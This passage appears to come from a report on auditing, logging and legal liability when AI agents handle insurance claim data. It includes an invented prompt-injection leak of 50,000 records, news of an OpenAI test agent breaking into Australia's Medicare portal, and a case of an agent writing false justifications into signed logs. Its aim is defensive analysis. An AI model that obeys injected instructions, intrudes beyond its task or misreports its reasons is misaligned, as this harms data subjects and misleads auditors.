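| Identification | What information does an agent's identity need? Should the identity last for one task or stay fixed? Should it be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries? | Whether a million emails share one agent identity or get one each |
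| Authentication | What counts as strong proof of an agent's identity? How should organisations issue, update and revoke its keys? | Who can cut the agent off at night, and how quickly |
| Authorisation | What is least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need? Can permissions change with the context? How can an agent prove its authority and convey its intent? How should it act on someone's behalf? | Which fields each type of email justifies reading |
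| Auditing and non-repudiation | How can agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof, verifiable way? How can organisations tie each action to a person's authorisation? | Which manager's name goes with an action that no clerk requested |

One of the authorisation questions is how sensitive data becomes when an agent combines it, and whether the user may see the combined answer. The reader rule partly answers this by letting only people who are allowed to read every source read the result. But combined data can be more sensitive than any of its parts. An employee might be allowed to see a claim's repair estimate and its payment history, and work out from the two together that the insurer is investigating the claim.

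Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for his November talk, that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which the concept paper had listed among the guidance it would apply. In October, NIST published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

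According to Biometric Update's summary, the ten principles call for each agent to have an identity separate from its user's but traceable to whoever launched it. They also call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for a record of each agent's actions that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. By mid-November, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, offered a summary of the comments and invited more on a rolling basis. The insurer can use NIST's questions as a checklist but has to answer them itself.

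### Five conditions for a defensible audit

Knowing which agent acted is only part of what an investigator needs. Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c its context, ν whether it complied with a stated policy, r who or what was responsible, and σ the protection on the evidence. Each part requires the record to meet a different condition:

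| Condition | Auditor's question | How the claims agent's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions (s) | What happened? | It shows that the agent queried the database, but not for which claim |
| Coverage of the whole run (c) | In what context? | It includes the letter sent, but not an earlier one that the gateway blocked |
| Checkable policy (ν) | Did the action comply? | It shows that a clerk approved something, but not what |
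| Attributable responsibility (r) | Who was responsible? | It names the booking agent, but not the agent that called it |
| Intact evidence (σ) | Can anyone trust the record? | An engineer can edit it without leaving a trace |

Recoverability can be measured with two numbers: the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and the share of necessary details preserved for those actions. Both are needed because a log can include every action and still be useless. For example, a log that records every database query but omits the claim numbers scores 100 per cent on the first measure and much lower on the second.

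Coverage is difficult to establish because, when the log contains no approval, an auditor can't tell whether nobody approved the letter or the system failed to record the approval. Explicit markers for the start and end of each stage would help, but Nian and colleagues regard this as an unsolved measurement problem.

Clerks who are asked to approve too many actions can develop confirmation fatigue and approve them without checking, so a clerk's name beside an approval is weak evidence that the clerk checked anything. NIST warns that overusing approvals undermines the accountability they were meant to provide.

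### How one missing field can make a question undecidable

Suppose the insurer requires a clerk to approve the exact text of any letter containing medical information. A claimant complains about one such letter, and the auditor finds these entries (all invented):

| Time | Event | Details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:41 | The agent opens claim 4471 | It read the payment date and a medical report |
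| 10:42 | The gateway blocks letter 17 | Medical content, no approval |
| 10:43 | The agent submits letter 18 | Same claim and recipient, medical content |
| 10:45 | Dana approves a letter | Dana's name, claim 4471 |
| 10:46 | The gateway sends letter 18 | The recipient's address |

The approval entry in the log omits the letter's number, so the log doesn't show whether Dana approved letter 18 or letter 17, which may still have been on her screen. The agent sent letter 18, so it complied if that was the one she approved. Otherwise, it sent a letter nobody had approved.

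Nian and colleagues state the general rule. Let F be the set of fields needed to check a policy, and let F̂(sᵢ) be the fields that the log preserves about step sᵢ. An auditor can decide whether the agent complied only if

F ⊆ F̂(s₁) ∪ F̂(s₂) ∪ … ∪ F̂(sₙ)

where s₁ to sₙ are all the steps that could bear on the policy. If a required field is missing from all of them, the result is "undecidable", and recording more events of the same kind doesn't change it. If the insurer's approval system never stores letter numbers, the same problem affects every medical letter it sends that year.

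The rule is slightly too strict, because an auditor can sometimes identify a violation without every field. If the log reliably covered all approvals and contained none for claim 4471, the auditor would not need the letter's number to find the violation. Proving compliance, however, does require the missing number.

The insurer can avoid this problem by writing out each policy and listing the fields needed to check it before designing the log. Software can help turn written policies into checkable rules. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) uses several language models to read a company's privacy policy and vote on what it permits. For each type of data, the rules cover when an agent may collect it, why it may process it, who may receive it and how long it may keep it. A program then compares the agent's data flows with these rules as the agent runs. The program relies on a detector to recognise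 sensitive data, so it can miss a flow if the detector fails to recognise the data.

Nian and colleagues' method covers only rules that can be checked mechanically, such as "this tool needs prior approval". It does not cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because applying that rule requires judgment about what a letter means.

### Four levels of protection against tampering

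Even a complete record is poor evidence if someone could have changed it. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries, so changing one of them invalidates the links after it.
- Level 3: a digital signature covers the entries, so an outsider can verify them without relying on the system that produced them.

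A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry depends on both the entry and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, H is the hash function, and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a toy function that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits.

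Suppose the insurer has fixed its approval system, and the log now shows that Dana approved letter 17 but the gateway sent letter 18. Starting from 0, the fingerprints are:

- h₁ = 0 × 31 + 4471 = 4,471, which gives 471
- h₂ = 471 × 31 + 17 = 14,618, which gives 618
- h₃ = 618 × 31 + 18 = 19,176, which gives 176

To hide the violation, an employee changes the approval to letter 18. An auditor who recalculates the chain then gets different results from the second entry onwards:

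| Entry | Stored fingerprint | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened claim 4471 | 471 | 471 |
| Dana approved letter 17 (changed to 18) | 618 | 619 |
| The gateway sent letter 18 | 176 | 207 |

However, if the employee can edit the whole log, they can replace the stored fingerprints with 619 and 207, and everything will match again. Someone could also delete the last entry, since the first two would still agree. The auditor can detect either change only with an independent copy of the latest fingerprint, 176. The insurer could send its auditor the latest fingerprint every hour. An append-only log at an outside company may therefore be harder to falsify than a hash chain in a file that the insurer's own staff can edit, so the four levels are not a strict ranking.

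Signatures have a similar limit. If the people who maintain the log can also use the signing key, they can change an entry and sign it again. Signing an old log doesn't show that it was accurate before it was signed. A valid signature proves only that the holder of the key signed the entry, which could have been wrong from the start.

### What the evidence supports

Nian and colleagues looked for evidence before, during and after an agent's run. Only software that operates during the run can capture every field an auditor might need, because nobody can later recover a detail that left no trace.

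A scanner can check an agent's code for weaknesses before deployment. An automated scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64 per cent of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that systems with such basic flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but the scan did not measure record-keeping directly.

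It is also unclear how many of the 617 findings are false alarms, since only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence category. When the researchers ran a later version on the AI assistant OpenClaw, it produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them as likely false alarms. Several of the six projects are also research prototypes, so the results may not apply to the product an insurer would buy.

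Evidence from running agents is more useful to the insurer. Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers, intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, checks it against policies, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the call and the decision. In 1,000 tests, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay.

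Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but the attacks came from a fixed set, and earlier defences with similar results failed against adaptive attackers. It also wrongly stopped 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. Assuming for illustration that each of the insurer's million tasks a year used five calls, that rate would produce 60,000 false alarms. Clerks would spend 2,000 hours a year on these at two minutes each. The experiment therefore shows that tamper-evident records take few resources to produce, but the checks that come with them can take a lot of staff time.

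If logs are missing, investigators may still be able to work out some of what happened from the agents' text. In another of the group's methods, each agent has a secret key that makes its model slightly more likely to use certain words. Someone with the keys can then estimate which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the tokens correctly.

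When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, attribution accuracy fell to between 21 and 25 per cent, compared with at most about 4 per cent for other methods. Guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time, although the other methods' low scores suggest that the test was harder than guessing among so few. The method also must influence the model's word choices, so an insurer that rents its model would need the supplier's help. Even then, the insurer could learn which agent probably wrote a passage, but not which files the agent opened or whether a clerk approved the letter.

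The group itself built all the tools used to produce this evidence, and it acknowledges that independent replication would strengthen its case. It also has not carried out a complete audit of a deployed agent, from the original record to a verdict.

### When the log contains the secrets

A record detailed enough to reconstruct a leak contains much of the data the insurer is trying to protect. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox. A medical agent has to be auditable because its errors could be catastrophic, but its audit trail may hold intimate details about patients that other people with access could use for their own purposes.

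They suggest layered audit trails, restricted access to incident records, selective disclosure, and retention rules that separate routine data from evidence a regulator might need. They would judge a design by whether claimants, regulators, courts and others can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

The insurer could keep its records in two layers. A routine log would contain task numbers, identities, claim numbers, the names of the fields the agent read, letter numbers, recipients, and the gateway's decisions, which is enough to check the approval rule. The full text of emails, claim files and letters would go into a separate encrypted store, which two people would have to open together after a reported incident.

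Even the routine log is sensitive. An entry showing that the agent read the "fraud notes" field suggests an investigation, although it contains none of the notes. The insurer therefore has to restrict access to this log too, and could replace revealing field names with codes.

The routine log can hold a fingerprint of each stored text, so that people can later check whether the text has changed. But a fingerprint does not hide a short secret, because a modern graphics card can calculate the SHA-256 fingerprints of all nine-digit account numbers within seconds. The insurer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each text before calculating its fingerprint, and keeping that number in the encrypted store.

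Separating the layers also lets the insurer delete personal data without breaking the hash chain. Data protection law limits how long the insurer may keep such data, but removing an entry from the chain would look like tampering. If the chain contains only fingerprints, the insurer can delete the text and its random number, and the chain remains valid.

However, deletion makes some questions impossible to answer. If the insurer deletes stored text after 90 days and a claimant complains on day 100, the routine log may show which files the agent opened, but not what it wrote about them. The insurer has to choose a retention period based on how long complaints usually take to arrive, and accept that it can't fully investigate some of the later ones. Nian and colleagues recognise this conflict between detailed records and data minimisation, but have not established which privacy techniques preserve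 enough detail for an audit.

### What a record cannot show

Keeping a record does not prevent a leak. If a letter containing a diagnosis reaches the wrong claimant, a perfect log helps the insurer explain what happened but cannot undo the disclosure. Software like Aegis can block a call as well as record it, but only if a policy forbids that call.

A log also covers only the channels that somebody chose to record. A log of the agent's own tool calls would not have included the image request that carried data out in the EchoLeak attack. Leaks through delays are harder to detect, because the log may contain every reply time without marking any of them as a leak. An analyst would have to compare the reply times for claimants under investigation with those for everyone else.

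To address NIST's question about logging an agent's intent, the insurer could have the model record its reason for each action, but this would be weak evidence of what caused the action. The model generates an explanation as it does any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the actual cause. A hidden instruction could make the agent attach another claimant's file and write that a clerk had requested it. The log would then contain a false explanation with a valid signature. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent's confident account can lead a human supervisor to trust it too readily, and argue that explanations support compliance only if they are faithful to how the system behaved.

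The investigator can get better evidence by restoring the exact text that the model received and running the agent many times with and without the suspicious line. If the agent attaches the wrong file in 60 of 100 runs with the line and in none of 100 without it (invented figures), the line is almost certainly the cause. But the investigator needs the full text from the encrypted store and the same version of the model, which the supplier may already have withdrawn.

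## Who is liable when an agent leaks data

After investigators work out how a leak happened, the people whose data leaked still need someone to compensate them. In an invented example, the insurer buys its claims agent from a vendor, which rents the language model from a model provider. One Friday, the vendor releases an update that accidentally switches off the gateway's check on attachments. Over the weekend, an attacker who has opened a claim under a false name sends an email containing a hidden instruction. The agent replies with a table of 50,000 claimants' names, diagnoses and bank details. The insurer had let the agent export whole tables, although the agent never needed to do so for its work.

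The attacker is clearly at fault but may be impossible to find or unable to pay. The others who could be liable are the insurer, which chose the agent and gave it too much access; the vendor, which broke the gateway; and the model provider, whose model followed an outsider's instructions. The agent cannot owe anyone compensation, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused him a refund. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this because the chatbot was part of the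 airline's website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than a leak. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for failing to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, not for every mistake the chatbot might make. But its reasoning about who is responsible for an automated system applies equally well to the insurer, which could not defend itself by blaming its agent.

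### Who has to be told, and how soon

On Monday at 10:00, an engineer at the vendor notices the large attachment and realises what happened. Article 33 of the GDPR requires a processor to tell the controller "without undue delay". It sets no limit in hours, so the insurer's contract should set one. The vendor calls the insurer on Tuesday at 10:00.

The insurer then has 72 hours, until Friday at 10:00, to notify the data protection authority, and must explain any delay beyond that. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national authorities, considers a controller aware of a breach once its processor has informed it. If the insurer discovers a leak itself, the 72 hours start when it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data. The notice must describe the breach, roughly how many people it affects, the likely consequences and the insurer's response.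 The insurer can send this information in stages, so an unfinished investigation is not a reason to delay the first notice.

The insurer does not have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, but it must still keep a record. If the risk is high, as with stolen diagnoses and bank details, it generally has to tell the people affected as well. These rules apply even to a single letter sent to the wrong claimant. An insurer that accepts a residual risk of 11 leaks a year therefore needs staff who can assess each one within three days.

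Other laws set their own deadlines for the same event:

| Law | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Vendor tells insurer | Without undue delay |
| GDPR | Insurer tells the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| GDPR | Insurer tells people at high risk | Without undue delay |
| DORA | Insurer tells its financial supervisor about a major incident | 4 hours after classing it as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware |
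| HIPAA | Supplier tells health insurer | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |
| HIPAA | Health insurer tells the people affected | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |

HIPAA allows more time to report a breach but is stricter about what counts as one. It presumes that any disclosure its Privacy Rule forbids is a breach unless the health insurer can show a low probability that the information was compromised. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the insurer must notify the US health department within 60 days.

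All these duties fall on the organisation that holds the data or on its suppliers. They do not fit cases where somebody else's agent breaks in.

### The Medicare portal

Such a case occurred in Australia in June 2026. The agency Services Australia runs a portal where researchers look up statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent's model was not public and lacked the usual safeguards.

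Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States).

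OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the portal's public interface, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. The information it obtained included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records.

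Services Australia did not notice the intrusion. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing its agents' past activity. OpenAI had begun that review after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI took another month to tell anyone in Australia. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security flaws. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

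OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the breach and giving notice of it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that people at the company had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, and that this was "not good enough". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes him as saying the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information".

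Kwon said OpenAI would now notify the affected party immediately and investigate with them. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the week before, the company had alerted the New South Wales government to a separate hack within 48 hours. OpenAI had also started monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use.

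Of the 84 days between the break-in and the email, 54 passed before OpenAI discovered the break-in and 30 afterwards. A 72-hour deadline like the GDPR's would have removed most of the 30 days but none of the 54, because it starts only when somebody knows about the breach. Nor would it have shortened the delay at the inbox. An insurer's contract with its vendor should therefore require monitoring as well as notice, and name a person who answers the telephone at night.

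### Why nobody was liable in Australia

OpenAI had no clear legal duty to report the break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that notifying was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australia's existing data breach rules cover personal information and apply to organisations that hold it, but the portal's files apparently contained none.

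Computer intrusion is a crime in Australia, and the deputy prime minister said the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. But the federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. So no court has decided whether an intrusion by an agent is an offence when nobody at the company intended it.

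A person whose information had been in the files might have sued. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore suggests in *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* that victims of such a breach could consider suing the AI provider for serious invasion of privacy, and use court procedures to obtain evidence. The claim, which Australia introduced in 2025, requires the invasion to be intentional or reckless. OpenAI says its models did things it did not intend, so a claimant would have to show that the company knew of the risk and unjustifiably took it.

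The government ordered a review of these gaps. Under the *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the review was to consider whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, though it did not publish the findings behind them. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 with mandatory reporting and a regulator that can impose penalties.

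Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that some of the recommendations only ask the government to "consider" a change. One of these is a new offence of failing to prevent harm. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a developer would be guilty if its model caused harm that the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. A developer that had taken those steps would not be guilty, however much harm its model did.

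### What a claimant has to prove under the GDPR

The insurer's claimants are in a stronger position than an Australian victim would have been. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage because of an infringement has a right to compensation from the controller or processor. The claimant has to prove an infringement, damage, and a causal link between them.

*A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024) explains that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) put the burden of proof on the controller in the Bulgarian revenue agency case. This makes an infringement easier to establish, because an outsider would find it difficult to show what was wrong with the insurer's security. The insurer would instead have to justify the agent's power to export tables and explain why nobody tested the vendor's update, and it would probably fail to do either.

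A criminal attack doesn't automatically excuse the controller. To escape liability, the insurer has to prove that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. In a later case about the legal publisher juris, the court added that a company cannot meet this test merely by blaming an employee who disobeyed instructions. The insurer is unlikely to meet it by blaming software either.

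According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023), a well-founded fear that someone may misuse leaked data can itself be damage, even without financial loss. In a German case in 2024, a shop assistant at the electronics chain Saturn handed one customer's credit documents to another and recovered them within half an hour. The CJEU held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse did not entitle the first customer to compensation if nobody had read the documents.

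The same ruling helps the insurer with the leaks its tests led it to expect. The court said that an employee's mistake in handing over a document was not enough to prove the company's security inadequate. The insurer could make a similar argument about a single misdirected letter, using its test results as evidence. But the claimant could reply that the insurer had no legal basis for disclosing her diagnosis to a stranger, however good its security was. The insurer would then have to show that it was in no way responsible for the letter its agent wrote.

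Damages per person are often small. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about €100 could be appropriate for someone who had merely lost control of data taken from Facebook. If all 50,000 of the insurer's claimants received that amount, the insurer would owe €5 million.

#### Controller, processor and model provider

The vendor is liable under Article 82 only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors, or acted outside the insurer's lawful instructions. Processors have their own duty to keep data secure, so the vendor would probably be liable for releasing an update that disabled the gateway. Model providers that process the claim files for the vendor are processors too, but a claimant would find it harder to show that the provider broke a duty, because everyone in the chain knew that models can follow injected instructions. If the provider did break a duty,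 the vendor would be liable to the insurer for it.

If the insurer and the vendor are both responsible, each owes the claimant the full amount, and whichever pays can then recover a share from the other. Jenkins and colleagues point out that existing laws assign duties to particular roles, which are hard to apply to an agent built from many suppliers' parts. Article 82 spares the claimant much of this problem, since she can sue the insurer and leave it to settle the matter with its suppliers. The insurer then needs evidence from those suppliers, which will be hard to get if the contract gives it no right to their logs.

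Separately from any compensation, a data protection authority can fine a company for inadequate security or late notification. The maximum fine is €10 million or 2 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Why product liability mostly leaves leaks out

The claimant might prefer to sue without arguing about the quality of anyone's security. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product. The vendor could be a manufacturer under these rules, and the model provider could be liable for a defective component.

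However, the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Its recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) exclude privacy infringements and pure economic loss when they occur on their own. A manufacturer could therefore be liable under the directive if its agent deleted a customer's family photographs, but generally not if the agent published them. Money stolen from an account using leaked bank details would also be excluded, as economic loss.

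The directive can still apply when a leak leads to harm that it covers. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a claimant who developed a depressive illness after a leak made her diagnosis public could have a case. Distress alone would not qualify. She would have to prove that the software was defective and caused the illness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

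An attacker's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and the manufacturer cannot exclude that liability by contract. Only individuals, or those who take over an individual's claim, can claim under the directive, so the insurer could not use it to recover its own notification costs from the vendor. The directive does not affect claims under the GDPR.

### Claims in the United States

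American claimants usually have to show that the insurer was careless. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so enforcement falls to the US health department and state attorneys general. They can act directly against the vendor if it is a business associate. The insurer may also be liable for a business associate that is its agent in the legal sense, which depends largely on how much control the insurer has over the work.

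For companies outside HIPAA, the Federal Trade Commission treats unreasonable security as an unfair business practice and broken promises about security as deception. It could investigate the vendor on either basis. State regulators are more likely to deal with the insurer, because states supervise most insurance business.

Individuals can sue for negligence under state law. They generally have to prove that the insurer owed them a duty, that its security was unreasonable, and that this caused them harm. States differ on whether the duty exists and what harm counts. California has made some claims easier by setting damages of roughly $100 to $800 per person for certain breaches, so victims don't have to prove a financial loss. They still have to show that a failure to maintain reasonable security caused the breach, and the law excludes much medical information that other laws protect.

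Federal courts also require a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims over the inaccurate files only for the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to outside businesses. By that reasoning, a person has a better case if an agent emailed their diagnosis to a stranger than if it only opened their file without needing to.

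Security standards can affect liability even when no law requires them. Ohio gives companies a defence to certain data breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST SP 800-53 or ISO 27001. These frameworks let a company decide much of what its agent may do, so an insurer might qualify for the defence without testing its agent for prompt injection.

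### Caps, indemnities and insurance

After compensating the claimants, the insurer can turn to the vendor, but only within the limits of their contract. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at a fixed sum or at the fees for one year. Suppose the leak costs the insurer €120 per record for compensation, notification, lawyers and investigators:

50,000 × €120 = €6 million

If the vendor's contract caps its liability at €1 million, the insurer bears €5 million of the loss (all figures invented), even if a court finds the vendor entirely at fault. The cap does not bind the claimants, who never signed the contract and can still sue the vendor for full compensation. Whether the vendor could then recover anything it paid above €1 million from the insurer depends on the contract and on national law.

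An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, for example from claimants' lawsuits. The insurer should check whether the indemnity is subject to the same cap, because it helps little if it is. The insurer could also negotiate a higher cap for data breaches and a clause stating that notification costs count as direct losses, since many contracts exclude indirect ones. A higher cap helps only to the extent that the vendor can pay. If the vendor's own contract with the model provider caps recovery at €200,000 (also invented), the vendor has to pay the rest itself.

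Sparke Helmore advises organisations to rely on strong contracts until the law adapts to autonomous AI. Jenkins and colleagues want researchers to develop models of responsibility that could shape such contracts. These models would set out which decisions and resources each party controls, what evidence is needed to judge its part in an incident, and when the duty to monitor, intervene or pay passes to someone else. In the invented breach, a contract based on such a model would have specified who had to test an update before it reached the gateway.

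The insurer can buy cyber insurance from another company to cover some of the remainder. Suppose its policy pays up to €3 million after a deductible of €500,000. The last column shows what happens if the policy excludes losses from AI:

| | Policy responds | AI exclusion applies |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | €6 million | €6 million |
| Vendor pays | €1 million | €1 million |
| Cyber policy pays | €3 million | Nothing |
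| Insurer bears | €2 million | €5 million |

Insurance exclusions for AI have become more common. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. Cyber policies are separate and vary widely, so cover depends on the wording of each policy. Some cover only security failures or unauthorised access. These may not cover a leak caused by an agent that attached the wrong file while using its own valid account, with no attacker involved.

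A company can also lose its insurance cover because of a false statement in its application. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy after a ransomware attack. It alleged that the manufacturer had wrongly claimed that all the relevant systems used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The two companies then agreed to cancel the policy. A company that tells an insurer its agent cannot export data, but has not checked, takes a similar risk.

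### Should a careful deployer have to pay?

Most of these rules excuse a company that took proper care, though they differ on who has to prove it. Some lawyers and economists prefer strict liability, under which whoever deploys an agent pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. The European Union has moved partly toward strict liability for products, but not for AI in general. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI.

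The economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) gives the classic argument for strict liability. A company that pays only when it is careless has a reason to be careful, but no reason to consider the harm that care doesn't prevent, so it will do too much of the harmful activity. Suppose, using invented figures, that the claims agent saves the insurer €300,000 a year but, even with every reasonable precaution, causes 11 leaks that each do €40,000 of harm, or €440,000 in total. If the law requires only care, the insurer pays for none of this harm and keeps the agent, although the agent does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the insurer would pay for all of it, so it would stop using the agent or limit it to letters that are less likely to cause harm.

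Strict liability also spares claimants from having to prove fault. This would be hard for them because the insurer and its suppliers have the logs, the test results and the engineers, while the claimant has only a letter telling her that a stranger has seen her diagnosis.

Defenders of a duty of care can point out that clerks leak data too. If clerks doing the same work caused 15 leaks a year, the harm would be €600,000. Under a strict rule for agents alone, the insurer would return the work to clerks, because the €440,000 in liability exceeds the €300,000 the agent saves. Four more people a year would then have their data leaked. To avoid this, the rule would have to cover clerks as well, which would be a much larger change in the law.

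A duty of care also encourages specific precautions. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. By his test, an insurer is careless if it refuses to spend €50,000 on a check that would prevent two of these leaks a year, which together would do €80,000 of harm. Strict liability gives the insurer the same reason to buy the check, but only if it expects to pay for the leaks. A small company that would go bankrupt after one large breach has less to lose than the harm it could cause, so it may skip the precaution and be unable to compensate anyone.

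If a company must pay for every leak it finds, it also has a reason not to look very hard. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in only because it reviewed its agents' past activity. Australia's review recommended exploring protections for developers who promptly report incidents and near misses. These protections could reduce penalties without reducing the compensation owed under strict liability, but a company would still save money by not finding leaks.

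Fines may also be too weak under either rule. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that the largest AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and wants those in charge to be criminally liable. His argument is about punishment and applies mainly to model developers. An insurer's claimants need compensation, which convicting a director would not provide.

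The GDPR takes a middle course by presuming the controller responsible and letting it prove otherwise. This helps a claimant who lacks evidence, but can still leave her uncompensated after an attack that good security failed to stop. The argument for strict liability is strongest for the ordinary leaks that the insurer estimated and accepted in its residual-risk statement. The insurer can predict their number, set money aside for them and include the cost in its premiums, while the claimants had no say in the decision. The argument is weaker for a new kind of attack that nobody in the insurer's position could have anticipated, because the insurer could not have prevented the harm or estimated its cost.

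## Deciding whether to deploy an agent

The insurer will have to pay for at least some of the leaks its agent causes, so it needs to decide whether the agent is worth that cost. Many companies have already decided that some agents are worth it. Surveys give a rough idea of how much security and legal requirements affected their decisions.

### How many companies use agents

In May and June, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Of the 595 respondents at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 per cent said their company was scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among the 1,035 respondents at smaller companies, the share stayed at 22 per cent.

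The survey defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow" and asked about each business function separately. A company scaling agents in just one function counts towards the 40 per cent, even if those agents only write code and never handle customer files. Only 44 respondents worked in insurance, too few for a reliable figure on insurers.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 69 per cent of the agents in its survey retrieved confidential data, although official guidance now advises against this. The study surveyed 306 practitioners and examined 20 cases in depth, according to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026).

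### What companies fear and what stops them

In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), nearly two-thirds of respondents from about 500 organisations named security and risk as the top barrier to fully scaling agents. These respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or were experts in them, so many of them work on risk. In a Harvard Business Review survey that Fortune (2025) covered, 31 per cent named cybersecurity and privacy as a main challenge, which was still the most common answer, ahead of output quality at 23 per cent.

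In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found that respondents to NIST's questions about agent security widely agreed that security concerns hold back adoption. But people who respond to such questions usually already think agent security is important.

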